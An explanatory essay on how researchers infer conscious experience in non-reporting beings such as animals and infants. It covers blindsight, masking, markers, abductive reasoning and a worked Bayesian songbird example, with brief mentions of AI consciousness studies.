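# Inferring conscious experience in beings that cannot report it: from sufficient mechanisms to probable conclusions

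## What is being inferred when a being cannot report its experience?

Adult humans can say what they see and feel, but newborn infants, non-human animals and some patients with severe brain injuries cannot. Philosophers and scientists who study consciousness therefore face the problem of how to know what these beings experience, if anything. One common approach is to look for a mechanism, in the brain or in how a mind handles information, that seems enough to produce a certain experience in people. Researchers then gather evidence that another group of beings has that mechanism, and conclude that the group probably has the experience too.

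In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that an investigator begins by examining his own mind, infers that similar behaviour in other people has similar mental causes, and then extends the inference to other species. The behaviourists, who from 1913 onwards wanted psychology to study only observable stimuli and responses, kept questions about animal minds out of the laboratory for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* connects the return of these questions with the growth of consciousness science since 2000. The answers matter in practice because people kill trillions of animals every year, and because much of the research behind human pain treatment uses rats, whose value as a model seems to depend on their having some version of pain.

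### Phenomenal consciousness

The word "consciousness" has several meanings, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another. Here it means phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A being is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like, for that being, to be in a given state. The phrase comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who in 1974 doubted that humans could know or imagine what it is like to be a bat, but assumed that it is like something. *Identifying Consciousness in Other Creatures* (Heredia Cedillo, Lambert and Morsella, 2024) gives deliberately simple examples, including nausea, breathlessness and ringing in the ears, and contrasts them with the reflex that adjusts the pupil of the eye, which runs without any accompanying feeling. An experience need not be complex, last long or make sense, so a creature that lived for only a few seconds and felt something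 in that time would count as conscious.

Being awake is different from having conscious experience. Many kinds of animals sleep and wake, and nobody disputes that a foraging bee is conscious in the sense of being awake. But people also have experiences while they are asleep, when they dream.

A harder distinction is between experience and the use of information. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block introduced the term "access consciousness" for information being available for reasoning and the rational control of action. A driver who brakes at a red light, and could explain why, has access to the colour of the light, while how the red looks to her is phenomenal. In healthy adults access and experience nearly always occur together, and philosophers disagree about whether either ever occurs without the other. Some hold that people experience more at any moment than they can access. If they are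 right, a test that detects experience through access will miss some of it, as Negro and Mudrik acknowledge in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*. Access can still be evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares fever and influenza, since a person can have either without the other, but a fever is still evidence of influenza.

Finally, self-consciousness is awareness of oneself, and it comes in degrees. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, suggest that a minimal degree may be widespread, because any complex animal that moves about must distinguish sensory changes caused by its own movement from those caused by changes in the world. Recognising one's body in a mirror takes more self-consciousness, and telling a story about one's life takes still more. Pain requires neither ability, and a newborn could feel it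 without thinking that she is the one in pain.

### Capacities, states and populations

The question "Does this crow see consciously?" can mean either whether the crow is having a conscious visual experience now or whether crows can have such experiences. A conscious capacity is the ability of a kind of being to have a certain experience, whether or not an individual is having it now. A patient under general anaesthetic feels no pain during surgery but keeps the capacity for it, and can feel pain again after waking. One episode of pain establishes the capacity, whereas an absence of pain on some occasion is little evidence that the capacity is missing.

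Most existing tests are designed to detect consciousness at the moment of testing. In one of them, researchers ask a patient who does not respond at the bedside to imagine playing tennis while a scanner records brain activity, then compare the recording with those of healthy people who follow the same instruction. A dreaming person would fail this test despite having experiences at the time. Negro and Mudrik conclude that failing such a test should often leave an observer's confidence that the person is conscious unchanged.

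The argument from mechanisms is usually about whether a population, meaning a group of beings such as newborns, crows or bees, has a capacity, such as the capacity to feel pain. The group whose experience is in question is the target population. Healthy adult humans are the source population, because their reports supply the first evidence about experience. A claim about a population concerns its typical members, so it is still true that humans feel pain even though a few people are born unable to. Everyday judgements about individuals rely on such claims without mentioning them. Someone who sees a friend snatch a hand from a hot pan assumes that people can feel pain and wonders only whether the friend is in pain now. The same assumption can't be made about a bee on a hot surface, because whether bees can feel pain is the question in dispute.

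A conclusion about a population will also be probabilistic. Negro and Mudrik point out that if the evidence gives a 0.6 chance that a being is conscious, this number describes the investigators' uncertainty, not how conscious the being is.

### Report, and why behaviour cannot simply replace it

In the nineteenth century, the physiologist David Ferrier applied electric current to the brains of animals. When he stimulated certain parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the animals behaved as if they were seeing, hearing or smelling something. Ferrier did not take this as proof that they were, warning that even the cry of a rabbit whose foot has been pinched might be a reflex without any pain. In the 1930s and 1940s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the cortex of epilepsy patients who were awake and could tell him what they experienced. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux,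 Michel and Lau, 2020) describes both cases. The contrast between them explains why report has a special place in research on people. It lets an experimenter separate the times when someone had an experience from the times when they did not, and then look for what differed in the brain. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux has called verbal report the gold standard of evidence in the field.

People can report their experience without speaking. Lawrence Weiskrantz, a psychologist, gave his patients "commentary keys", which they pressed after each answer to indicate whether they had consciously seen the stimulus or had answered on some other basis. Pressing a key is also behaviour, but it is especially valuable because the patient is commenting on her own seeing, whereas an ordinary response concerns only the thing in front of her. Reports can also be wrong. Surgeons have treated some people with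 severe epilepsy by cutting the connections between the two halves of the brain. Experimenters showed the command "stand up" to only the non-speaking half of one such patient's brain. He stood up, and when they asked why, he said that he had needed to stretch.

Blindsight shows the problem with using skilled behaviour as a substitute for report, because people with the condition respond accurately to visual stimuli they deny seeing. Weiskrantz had removed the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, from a monkey named Helen, who afterwards seemed blind. Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, recalls how as a doctoral student he coaxed her with pieces of apple. Within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light, and seven years later she ran around an arena full of obstacles picking peanuts off the floor. Helen could not report whether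 she saw the peanuts, but Weiskrantz could question DB, a man who had lost half of his visual field after surgeons removed a growth affecting the visual cortex on the opposite side of his brain. DB insisted that he saw nothing there, but when pressed to guess, he gave the location and shape of objects correctly, which surprised him. Other patients, according to the survey *Unconscious knowledge*, can tell an X from an O in the blind region, or walk around obstacles without prompting.

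Masking opens a similar gap in people with undamaged brains. The experimenter flashes a word or picture for a few hundredths of a second and follows it at once with another pattern, the mask. Viewers commonly report only the mask, yet the hidden word can still speed up or bias their next response. (Researchers also use masking to look for the mechanisms of experience, since it changes what people report while the stimulus stays nearly the same.)

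Researchers still dispute whether any of this perception is wholly unconscious. A person with a very dim experience may decline to call it seeing, particularly if they can only answer yes or no. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, reproduced the usual blindsight results in a patient, GR, but a further experiment showed signs that GR had conscious but severely degraded vision. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* cites studies in which blindsight seems to disappear once people rate their experience on a four-step scale. *The nature of blindsight*, a review by Derrien, Garric and colleagues (2022), presents evidence that the perception is unconscious. Another patient, GY, responded correctly to stimuli in his blind field but fell to chance when he had to give the opposite of what he was shown ("right" for an arrow pointing left, for example), as if he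 could use the information only to trigger a direct answer. When experimenters adjust a task so that patients do equally well in the sighted and blind parts of the visual field, the patients still report awareness only in the sighted part.

That last result matters most for animals, because it holds on either reading. Even if the blind field contains faint experience, equal performance has gone together with very unequal experience, so performance alone is a poor guide to what someone experiences. Weiskrantz concluded that an animal's fitting response to a visual stimulus does not, on its own, show that the animal is conscious of what it sees. Humphrey goes much further and takes blindsight as a model for the mental life of most animal species. His case relies on an evolutionary story that he admits can be at best partly right, but it describes a real alternative, in which a bee finds flowers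 the way DB found shapes.

Training animals to report their experience is of limited help. Birch and colleagues describe experiments in which monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex were taught to signal whether a stimulus is present. The monkeys signal "absent" for stimuli in the affected region, but still use information about those stimuli when they have to choose between options. Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey thought it likely, based on such studies, that monkeys have visual experience, which Weiskrantz found "easy to accept, but not to prove". A monkey that presses the key for "absent" might be commenting on its experience, or merely classifying what is on the screen. Some sceptics distrust all non-verbal evidence. Birch and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the lack of verbal report rules out a science of animal consciousness should be prepared to say the same about infants.

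### Mechanisms, conditions and markers

Since the same behaviour can occur with and without reported experience, researchers study the mechanisms that produce it. A mechanism is a set of organised parts and activities that together produce a capacity. In an old-fashioned doorbell, pressing the button closes a circuit, the current magnetises a coil, and the coil pulls a small hammer against the bell. One can describe this mechanism by its wiring or by its stages (press, signal, sound). Researchers likewise describe the mechanisms of experience in neural terms, about cells and regions of the brain, or in cognitive terms, about how a mind stores and uses information.

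A condition is sufficient for a result if it is enough to bring the result about, and necessary if the result cannot occur without it. If the rest of a car works, a working petrol engine is sufficient for driving it, though the engine could not move the car without those other parts. A petrol engine is not necessary, because an electric motor would also do. Fuel is necessary for the petrol engine to run but not sufficient, because the engine also needs working spark plugs. Similarly, a mechanism is sufficient for an experience if its working is enough for that experience, and other mechanisms might be enough too.

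A marker is an observable feature, behavioural or neural, that researchers take as evidence of experience. Negro and Mudrik compare markers to smoke as a sign of fire. Theatres make smoke without fire and a gas ring burns without smoke, so markers can mislead in both directions. One proposed marker is trace conditioning, a form of learning in which, for instance, a tone sounds and a puff of air hits the eye a second later. There is evidence that people learn the connection only if they consciously experience the tone, the puff and the interval between them. If an animal learns it, that is therefore some evidence of conscious perception, though Birch and colleagues do not call it conclusive. Researchers disagree about organisms that show few or no markers. *Can a marker approach exclude?* distinguishes researchers who infer that such organisms lack consciousness from others who think that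 no verdict is possible.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

Concluding from a marker or a mechanism that a being has an experience requires an inference, and inferences differ in how firmly they support their conclusions. Suppose a woman knows that the street gets wet whenever it rains, and hears that it rained in the night. She can deduce that the street got wet, which means that if her premises are true, her conclusion must be true. But if she knows only that the street is wet, she cannot deduce that it rained, because a street-cleaning lorry also leaves the street wet.

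Now suppose she has kept records. On 96 of the last 100 mornings on which the street was wet, her rain gauge had water in it. The street is wet today, so it probably rained. This is induction in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), an inference that appeals only to observed frequencies.

Even without records, she can look out of the window. The street, the roofs and the tops of the parked cars are all wet. A cleaning lorry would have left the roofs dry. Rain explains everything she sees better than the alternatives do, so she concludes that it probably rained. This is abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Here, "abduction" always means accepting a hypothesis as probable because of how well it explains the evidence. Philosophers sometimes use the term in its older sense, which is thinking up hypotheses.

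Abduction has two weaknesses that matter for inferring experience. First, new information can remove the support for a conclusion without showing it to be false. If the woman learns that firefighters were testing their hoses over the rooftops last night, it may still have rained, but the wet roofs no longer give her much reason to think so. Second, she has compared only the explanations that occurred to her, and the best of those may be what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called "the best of a bad lot".

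In people, investigators can check other signs of experience against reports and count how often they agree, although reports are imperfect. Crows and bees cannot give such reports, so nobody can count how often a bee that behaved as if hurt was in pain. Crows clearly find food by sight, and bees clearly respond to damaging heat. The question is what would justify concluding that crows see consciously or that bees feel pain.

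## How does the argument run from mechanism to experience, and which steps are abductive?

The argument from mechanisms has two stages, one from observations to a mechanism and one from the mechanism to an experience.

As a simplified example, suppose researchers want to know whether songbirds can consciously hear. According to global workspace theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, a person consciously hears a sound when the brain keeps information about it active and shares it with many of its systems at once, such as those for memory and planning. Its supporters also hold that some tasks are impossible without this sharing, such as noticing that the overall pattern in a series of sounds has changed. Let M be the workspace that shares the information, C conscious hearing, and E the birds' noticing of a changed pattern. The argument then runs as follows.

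1. M is sufficient for C.
2. If songbirds had M, researchers would expect to find E.
3. Researchers find E.
4. So songbirds probably have M.
5. So songbirds probably have C.

Step 1 is the sufficiency claim and step 4 is the presence claim. Step 5 is about the capacity for conscious hearing, which a bird would keep even in dreamless sleep.

### Why the argument goes through a mechanism

Negro and Mudrik, in *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, describe a shorter argument that omits the mechanism: the hypothesis that an animal is conscious would explain what researchers observe, and no other hypothesis explains it as well, so the animal is probably conscious. When the observations concern behaviour, this argument depends on experience itself explaining what the animal does, and some people have denied that experience explains any behaviour.

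The biologist T. H. Huxley was one of them. In 1874 he reported that a frog still made very similar reflex movements with its spinal cord cut or large parts of its brain missing. He assumed that a frog without a brain could not be conscious, and concluded that consciousness is unnecessary for behaviour, in people as well as frogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an opposing argument from William James, who noticed that burning hurts but breathing does not. James argued that natural selection could have matched feelings to the body's needs in this way only if feelings affect what animals do.

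The longer argument does not depend on how this dispute is settled. In step 4, the mechanism explains the birds' behaviour, which a follower of Huxley can accept. He can also accept step 5, because a mechanism could be enough to produce an experience even if the experience has no effects of its own. Including the mechanism also has the practical advantage that physiologists can check step 4 independently of the original test, by recording from a bird's brain and looking for further signs of a workspace, although nobody has a comparable way of checking step 5.

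### Where the deduction stops

The argument "M is sufficient for C, and songbirds have M, so songbirds have C" is deductively valid, so new evidence about songbirds could overturn the conclusion only by showing that a premise is false. A sceptic who rejects the conclusion therefore has to say which premise they doubt.

Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, give an argument of the same form about AI systems. They claim there is a realistic possibility that certain computational features, such as a global workspace, suffice for consciousness and that some AI systems will have these features in the near future. This is much weaker than claiming that both are probable.

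The difference matters because doubts about the premises add up, so two premises that each seem fairly safe can give the conclusion only weak support. Suppose someone gives the sufficiency claim a probability of 0.8 and the presence claim 0.7. If they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The conclusion might still be true if one of them is false, since songbirds might hear consciously by some other mechanism, but the argument gives no reason to think so.

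Both premises depend partly on inference. Researchers compare the sounds that people report hearing with those they miss, and infer that a workspace is sufficient for conscious hearing from the theory that best explains the difference, which is an abductive step. Applying this result to songbirds takes another inference, and philosophers dispute whether that one rests on the similarity between birds and people, on explanation, or on both.

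The presence claim depends on steps 2 and 3, where an abduction is easily mistaken for a deduction. "If songbirds had M, they would show E. They show E. So they have M" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, although it looks much like the valid argument above. A bankrupt shop's door will be locked, but a shop's door may also be locked because it is Sunday. Similarly, songbirds might notice the changed pattern using something much simpler than a workspace.

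A failed test is also only evidence that a songbird lacks M. If M guaranteed E, any songbird that failed would have to lack M, but under step 2 researchers would only expect E from a bird with M. A bird with a workspace might still fail because it was frightened or had not learned what the experimenters wanted.

Scientists nevertheless reason from E to M all the time, often successfully. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was deviating from the orbit Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed that an undiscovered planet was pulling on it, and astronomers soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case as an example of abduction. As a deduction, "a planet would cause these deviations, the deviations occur, so there is a planet" would be the same fallacy. The astronomers' reasoning was good because they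 also considered whether Newton's theory was false, and found this much less plausible given the theory's long run of successes. Step 4 likewise requires comparing M with whatever else could produce E.

Step 5 reverses the direction of explanation. Researchers infer M because it explains the behaviour they have observed in the birds. In step 5, they infer conscious hearing, which they are trying to establish, from M because M would explain it. Negro and Mudrik call this inference *from* the best explanation, a term from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Peter Lipton. In Lipton's example, someone notices that it is very cold outside and infers that the car will not start. The cold would explain the failure, and given what the driver knows about cars, that is a reason to expect it.

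Some researchers begin at this point because they observe the mechanism more or less directly. According to recurrent processing theory, conscious perception consists in signals looping back within the brain's sensory areas. A physiologist who records such loops in a bird does not need to infer the mechanism from behaviour, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether the loops are sufficient for conscious perception.

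### The argument in probabilities

Probabilities make it possible to say how much support the conclusion receives. P(C|E) stands for the probability of C given E, here the probability that songbirds consciously hear, given that they passed the test. To calculate it, one lists the mechanisms that songbirds might have, so that exactly one entry on the list is true. For each entry Mi, one multiplies the probability of C given that mechanism by the probability of the mechanism given the evidence, and then adds up the results:

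P(C|E) = sum over all i of P(C|Mi) × P(Mi|E)

The formula follows from the rules of probability and the assumption that E bears on C only through the mechanism. This means that once researchers know which mechanism the birds have, they can learn nothing more from the test result about whether the birds consciously hear. The assumption would fail if a workspace sometimes operated without experience and birds with a workspace passed the test more often when experience was present. Passing would then be evidence of experience even among birds already known to have a workspace. One remedy is to divide M into narrower candidates, such as a workspace that shares information widely and one that shares it with only a few systems.

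*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) uses a weighted average of this kind for AI systems. Its weights express how likely each level of a system is to be the critical one for consciousness. They are supposed to come from philosophical argument, so evidence about the particular system does not change them. For songbirds, the weights have to change with the evidence, because the test is meant to find out which mechanism the birds have.

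Bayes' rule determines how the candidates' probabilities change when the test finds E. We multiply each candidate's prior, its probability before the test, by the probability of finding E if that candidate is true. We then rescale the results to add up to 1.

The numbers in the following table are invented. M means that the birds have a workspace. A means that they have no workspace but do have a mechanism that keeps a running tally of recent sounds and triggers a response when a new sound does not fit, without sharing anything more widely. M and A therefore cannot both be true.

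| Candidate | Prior | Probability of E if true | Prior × probability of E | Probability after finding E | Probability of C if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (workspace) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.574 | 0.9 |
| A (tally only) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.383 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 0.1 |

Before the test, the probability of C is 0.3 × 0.9 for the workspace plus 0.7 × 0.1 for everything else, or 0.34. The fourth column adds up to 0.47, and dividing each of its entries by that total gives the fifth column. After the birds pass, the probability of C is 0.574 × 0.9 + 0.426 × 0.1, or about 0.56, so conscious hearing is now somewhat more likely than not.

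Now suppose nobody had thought of the tally, and its prior of 0.3 had gone to "neither", raising that to 0.7. The same birds pass the same test. Since a bird with neither mechanism would pass only one time in twenty, M now seems almost the only explanation for the result. Its probability rises to about 0.89, and that of C to about 0.81. The researchers are much more confident only because they overlooked a rival explanation.

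The best remedy is a second test that a bird with only a tally would probably fail. Suppose the probability of passing it is 0.8 for birds with M, 0.1 for birds with A, and 0.05 for birds with neither. If the birds pass this test as well, the probability of C rises from 0.56 to about 0.84. The calculation assumes that, once the mechanism is fixed, passing one test doesn't change the chance of passing the other. If the birds passed both tests by picking up cues from the experimenter, the second result would add very little evidence.

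### What the calculation implies for real tests

Before the first test, M and A were equally probable. Afterwards M was only one and a half times as probable as A, because that is the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6. Most of the rise in C came from nearly eliminating "neither". If birds with A had been just as likely to pass as birds with M, the test would have left M and A equally probable, and C would have reached only 0.49. The second test was useful because birds with M were eight times as likely to pass it as birds with A. If its three probabilities had been the same as the first test's, passing it would have raised C to only 0.65. An experimenter who wants to strengthen the conclusion should therefore look for a task that birds with the most plausible rival mechanism could not do, rather than one that is just more impressive.

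Evidence for M cannot raise the probability of C above P(C|M), as long as no other candidate makes C more probable than M does. This is because the probability of C is a weighted average of its probabilities under each candidate, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the example the ceiling is 0.9, which is generous given how much researchers disagree about theories of consciousness. If P(C|M) were 0.5, the probability of C would be only about 0.47 after songbirds passed both tests, even though they would then almost certainly have a workspace. Better experiments on birds could not raise that limit, which depends on how strong the case is that M is sufficient for C.

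People who disagree about sufficiency will therefore reach different conclusions from the same experiments. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a Bayesian model for AI systems that includes a range of stances on what indicates consciousness, such as recurrent processing, control of a body, and broad similarity to living organisms. Someone who takes the last stance might think songbirds are conscious whether or not they have a workspace, so the sound-pattern test would hardly matter to her.

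The same holds when researchers fail to find M. If they established that songbirds have no workspace, the probability of C in the example would fall from 0.34 to 0.1. How strongly this counts against conscious hearing depends on the probability of C without M. The example's value of 0.1 is invented, and research showing that M is sufficient cannot supply the real one. If birds without a workspace had an even chance of hearing consciously by other means, the probability of C would start at 0.62 and fall only to 0.5. The two camps described in *Can a marker approach exclude?* can be understood as disagreeing about this number. Those who conclude that a creature without the relevant markers lacks consciousness must think experience is improbable without them, while those who give no verdict see no basis for any particular value.

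### Explanation and the choice of numbers

The argument relies on abduction, but the formula has no term for how well a hypothesis explains anything. Van Fraassen objected that a rule giving good explanations extra probability either agrees with Bayes' rule, and so adds nothing, or departs from it. Someone who departs from it can come to regard as fair a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

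Some defenders of abduction accept that it departs from Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Igor Douven and others in which rules that favor better explanations sometimes give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner than Bayes' rule does, a benefit that might outweigh the risk of losing some bets. Lipton instead kept Bayes' rule and proposed that people use explanatory considerations to choose the probabilities it starts from, which are their priors and, where necessary, the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis.

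Lipton's account fits the songbird case well. Nobody has counted how many species with a workspace notice changes in a pattern of sounds, so a researcher arrives at 0.9 and 0.6 by working out how each mechanism would deal with the sounds, and sets the priors by asking how well each one fits what biologists know about bird brains. These judgements are fallible. In experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. Other studies have found that thinking of an explanation for a possible event makes people overestimate how likely the event is. A researcher who has spent years developing a workspace theory can easily picture how a workspace would produce the birds' behaviour, and this may lead her to put its probability too high.

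### The best of a bad lot

The overlooked tally is a small instance of van Fraassen's best-known objection to abduction. Comparing the explanations on a list shows which of them is best. To conclude that the best one is true, a researcher must also have grounds to believe that no explanation missing from the list is as good, and the comparison does not provide them. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997), including van Fraassen himself, restate the argument in *A Defence of Van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*. The philosopher Stathis Psillos had taken it to mean that the truth is probably not on the list. They reply that van Fraassen said only that the best theory "may well be" the best of a bad lot, and that defenders of abduction must give a reason to think the truth is on the list.

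Later philosophers disagree about what the objection requires. Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, takes it to assume that the truth is always more likely to lie among explanations nobody has considered. That assumption would be hard to defend for songbirds or any other case. The 1997 version is harder to dismiss because it requires only a reason that researchers ought to be able to give.

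The argument from indifference is a related but more radical objection. It holds that any favoured explanation may have many equally good rivals that nobody has thought of, all incompatible with it. At most one of these explanations can be true, so the favoured one is probably false. Ladyman and colleagues concede that van Fraassen had not shown that such rivals always exist, but argue that the possibility is enough to leave the inference unwarranted. They also cite real cases in physics, where Bohm's mechanics makes the same predictions as elementary quantum mechanics, but acknowledge that physics may be unusual in this respect. Biologists can often distinguish rival mechanisms by experiment, as the second songbird test would do. But a sceptic can propose that songbirds have a workspace exactly like ours and no experience, and no test of the birds' behaviour would distinguish that hypothesis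 from the one that they are conscious. In the songbird calculation, this doubt bears on P(C|M), which rests on the case for sufficiency.

Completing the list with "none of the above" is an obvious reply to the bad lot problem, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such an entry is too vague for anyone to say what would follow from it. The songbird table has such an entry, "neither", and hides its vagueness behind a figure of 0.05, which has the least support of any number in the table. If "neither" includes mechanisms that nobody has imagined, some of them might make songbirds very good at the task. Raising the figure to 0.3 lowers the probability of C after the first test from 0.56 to about 0.48.

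Lipton tried a bolder version, in which a researcher compares a hypothesis only with its own negation and so leaves out no possibility. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, answers with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. The hypothesis that someone broke in explains all of this, and its negation explains none of it. But the negation of almost any other story, however far-fetched, would also explain none of it. Researchers who accepted whichever of the two explained more would therefore accept nearly every hypothesis that explains anything.

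Psillos defended abduction by appealing to background knowledge, arguing that the theories scientists already accept rule out most possible hypotheses. Ladyman and colleagues object that the well-known arguments for believing those theories also rely on abduction. This objection has more force in a debate about whether abduction is ever justified than in a dispute about songbirds, where both sides accept the same physiology and evolutionary biology. That shared knowledge narrows the list of mechanisms a bird brain might contain, but it helps much less in deciding which of them could work without conscious experience.

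Jonah Schupbach holds that the objection faults abduction for failing to do something no form of inference can do. Deduction from false premises can also lead to a false conclusion, and nobody considers that a defect of deduction. Dellsén rejects this reply as well. Even if Schupbach is right about abduction as a form of inference, a researcher who has to decide whether songbirds are conscious still needs to know whether the true explanation is among those she is considering.

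Other philosophers accept the objection and revise the rule. Alan Musgrave and Lipton would let someone infer the best explanation only if it is also good enough in its own right. Under this rule, a detective with five implausible suspects should not accuse the least implausible one. But nobody has provided a clear standard for "good enough". Theo Kuipers would instead weaken the conclusion, inferring only that the best explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals. The first songbird test would then show that the workspace hypothesis is closer to the truth than the tally hypothesis. That conclusion is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether songbirds consciously hear.

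Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, argues that researchers may use abduction only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available explanations, which they usually acquire fairly late in an inquiry. This condition is demanding but practical for the presence claim. Before concluding that songbirds have a workspace, researchers would have to find out what simpler mechanisms can do with a series of sounds, and test the birds on tasks where those mechanisms would fail.

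The sufficiency claim is further from meeting it, because researchers have not agreed on which theory best explains conscious experience in people. Given the current state of the field, Negro and Mudrik think that arguments for consciousness in other beings are weak abductions. These pick out a hypothesis that deserves further testing, whereas strong abductions justify accepting a hypothesis as true.

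Despite his objection, van Fraassen thinks someone can come to believe a hypothesis because it explains the evidence without being irrational, but he denies that any rule requires everyone else to believe it too. On his view, one researcher could conclude that songbirds consciously hear, and another could withhold judgement on the same evidence, without either making a mistake in reasoning.

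## How is a mechanism shown to be sufficient for experience in people?

To argue that a mechanism is sufficient for experience, researchers start with people who can say what they experience. They use the contrastive method, which compares occasions when someone reports an experience with occasions that are as similar as possible except that she reports none, and looks for what else differs. Birch (2020) notes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that this method assumes healthy adults can report their experiences accurately.

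### Changing the experience but not the stimulus

Ideally, the stimulus would stay exactly the same while the experience changed. Binocular rivalry comes close to this. The experimenter shows one picture to the left eye and a different one to the right, and the viewer sees each picture in turn instead of a mixture, although neither picture changes. Researchers can record how brain activity shifts as one picture replaces the other in experience. Researchers also use the attentional blink, in which a person watching a rapid stream of letters for two targets often misses the second one if it follows soon after the first.

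In 2018, Travers, Frith and Shea used masking to find out what people can learn from a cue they do not see. As Birch describes the study, they flashed two arrowheads on each trial, both pointing left or both pointing right, and sometimes followed them with a mask that hid them. A target then appeared on one side of the screen, and the participant had to indicate which side. The arrowheads gave a clue to the target's location, but the experimenters could reverse the relationship, so participants who relied on the clue had to relearn it. They tested people in blocks of 100 trials.

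The arrowheads primed a response in the direction they pointed even when the participant had not seen them, so the hidden arrowheads must have affected the systems that prepare a movement. But only participants who saw the arrowheads learned their current relation to the target and changed their responses when that relation reversed. The experimenters also looked for a subtler kind of learning, in which people rely less on a cue once it becomes less accurate (dropping from 90% to 70%, for example). They found no sign of it with hidden cues.

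These results have two limits. Blocks of 100 trials test only fast learning, so people might still learn from hidden cues over thousands of trials. A mask also probably weakens the brain's signal as well as removing the experience, and that might explain the failure to learn. The priming shows only that some of the signal survived. A stricter comparison would match the signal's strength in both conditions, much as the blindsight researchers adjusted their task until patients performed equally well in both parts of the visual field.

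### Abilities that seem to depend on conscious perception

Rapid reversal learning is one of several abilities that people seem to lose when they do not consciously perceive a stimulus. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam (2025) lists two others, one of which is overriding a prime. Debner and Jacoby (1994) studied this by flashing a word (the prime), then showing people the beginning of a word and asking them to complete it with any word except the one just flashed. People could avoid the flashed word if they had seen it, but tended to answer with it when the flash was too brief for them to notice it.

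The other ability is combining information from different senses. In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips move changes which syllable a listener hears. Palmer and Ramsey (2012) hid the lips using flash suppression, in which a flickering pattern shown to one eye keeps a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness. The McGurk effect then disappeared. They concluded that information can influence another sense only if the person consciously perceives its source.

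Scott and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2018 with evidence that people can learn to associate a sound with a sight while conscious of neither. The sounds were spoken names, and the experimenters excluded anyone who reported hearing the name. Birch objects that some of the remaining participants may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name, and he considers the evidence inconclusive.

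The evidence on trace conditioning, in which people learn to link a tone to a puff of air that follows after a gap, is similarly mixed. Clark and Squire gave people a distracting task, and those who could not afterwards report how the tone and the puff were related had failed to learn the link. They could still learn it when the tone and the puff overlapped. Two other research groups confirmed that learning across the gap requires awareness, but one of them found that learning with an overlap does too. Some psychologists now think that all human learning of associations depends on awareness, which would mean that trace conditioning is not special in this respect.

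McKilliam proposes that the brain has a distinct way of processing information that feels like something and also makes all these abilities possible. The variety of the abilities supports this inference to the best explanation. However, the inference does not identify the mechanism, and it depends on the assumption that participants did not experience the stimuli they failed to report.

### Unseen or only faintly seen?

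The philosopher Ian Phillips disputes that assumption. When someone has to say whether a stimulus was present, her answer depends on how strong the sensory signal is and on how strong it must be before she will say yes, which psychologists call her criterion. Suppose a masked arrowhead produces a faint experience, with a strength of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. A participant whose criterion is 1 will say she saw it, and one whose criterion is 4 will say she did not, although their experiences are equally strong. In a debate with Block about unconscious perception, Phillips argued that people who fail to report a stimulus they can still discriminate may always be perceiving it consciously but applying a cautious criterion.

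The problem extends beyond blindsight. Phillips, in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, points out that people also perform above chance while reporting little or no awareness in experiments with masking, flash suppression and the attentional blink. If they had faint experiences in these experiments, researchers have been comparing clear experience with faint experience rather than with no experience. A mechanism that is active only when people report seeing something might still be sufficient for experience, but the contrast would no longer be a reason to think it produces experience, because whatever produced the faint experience was also active when people reported nothing.

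Finer reports, such as ratings on the four-step scale used in some blindsight studies, help only partly, because people may still differ in how much experience they count as a "brief glimpse", for example. The philosopher Matthias Michel and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau reply that in the relevant cases the criterion is part of perception itself and does not merely affect what people say afterwards. On their view, a signal below the criterion produces no experience. Phillips disagrees and doubts that better measurements could settle the question.

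In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam replies that researchers can find errors in people's reports without an infallible measure to check them against. He compares the problem to measuring temperature. People first judged temperature by touch, then noticed that fluids expand when they feel hotter, and eventually trusted thermometers enough to correct judgements made by touch. He applies the same reasoning to mental imagery. Among people who say they can picture things in their minds, imagery affects pupil size, influences which of two rival pictures they see first, and makes frightening stories more frightening. If someone claimed to have vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, the best explanation might be that the claim was mistaken.

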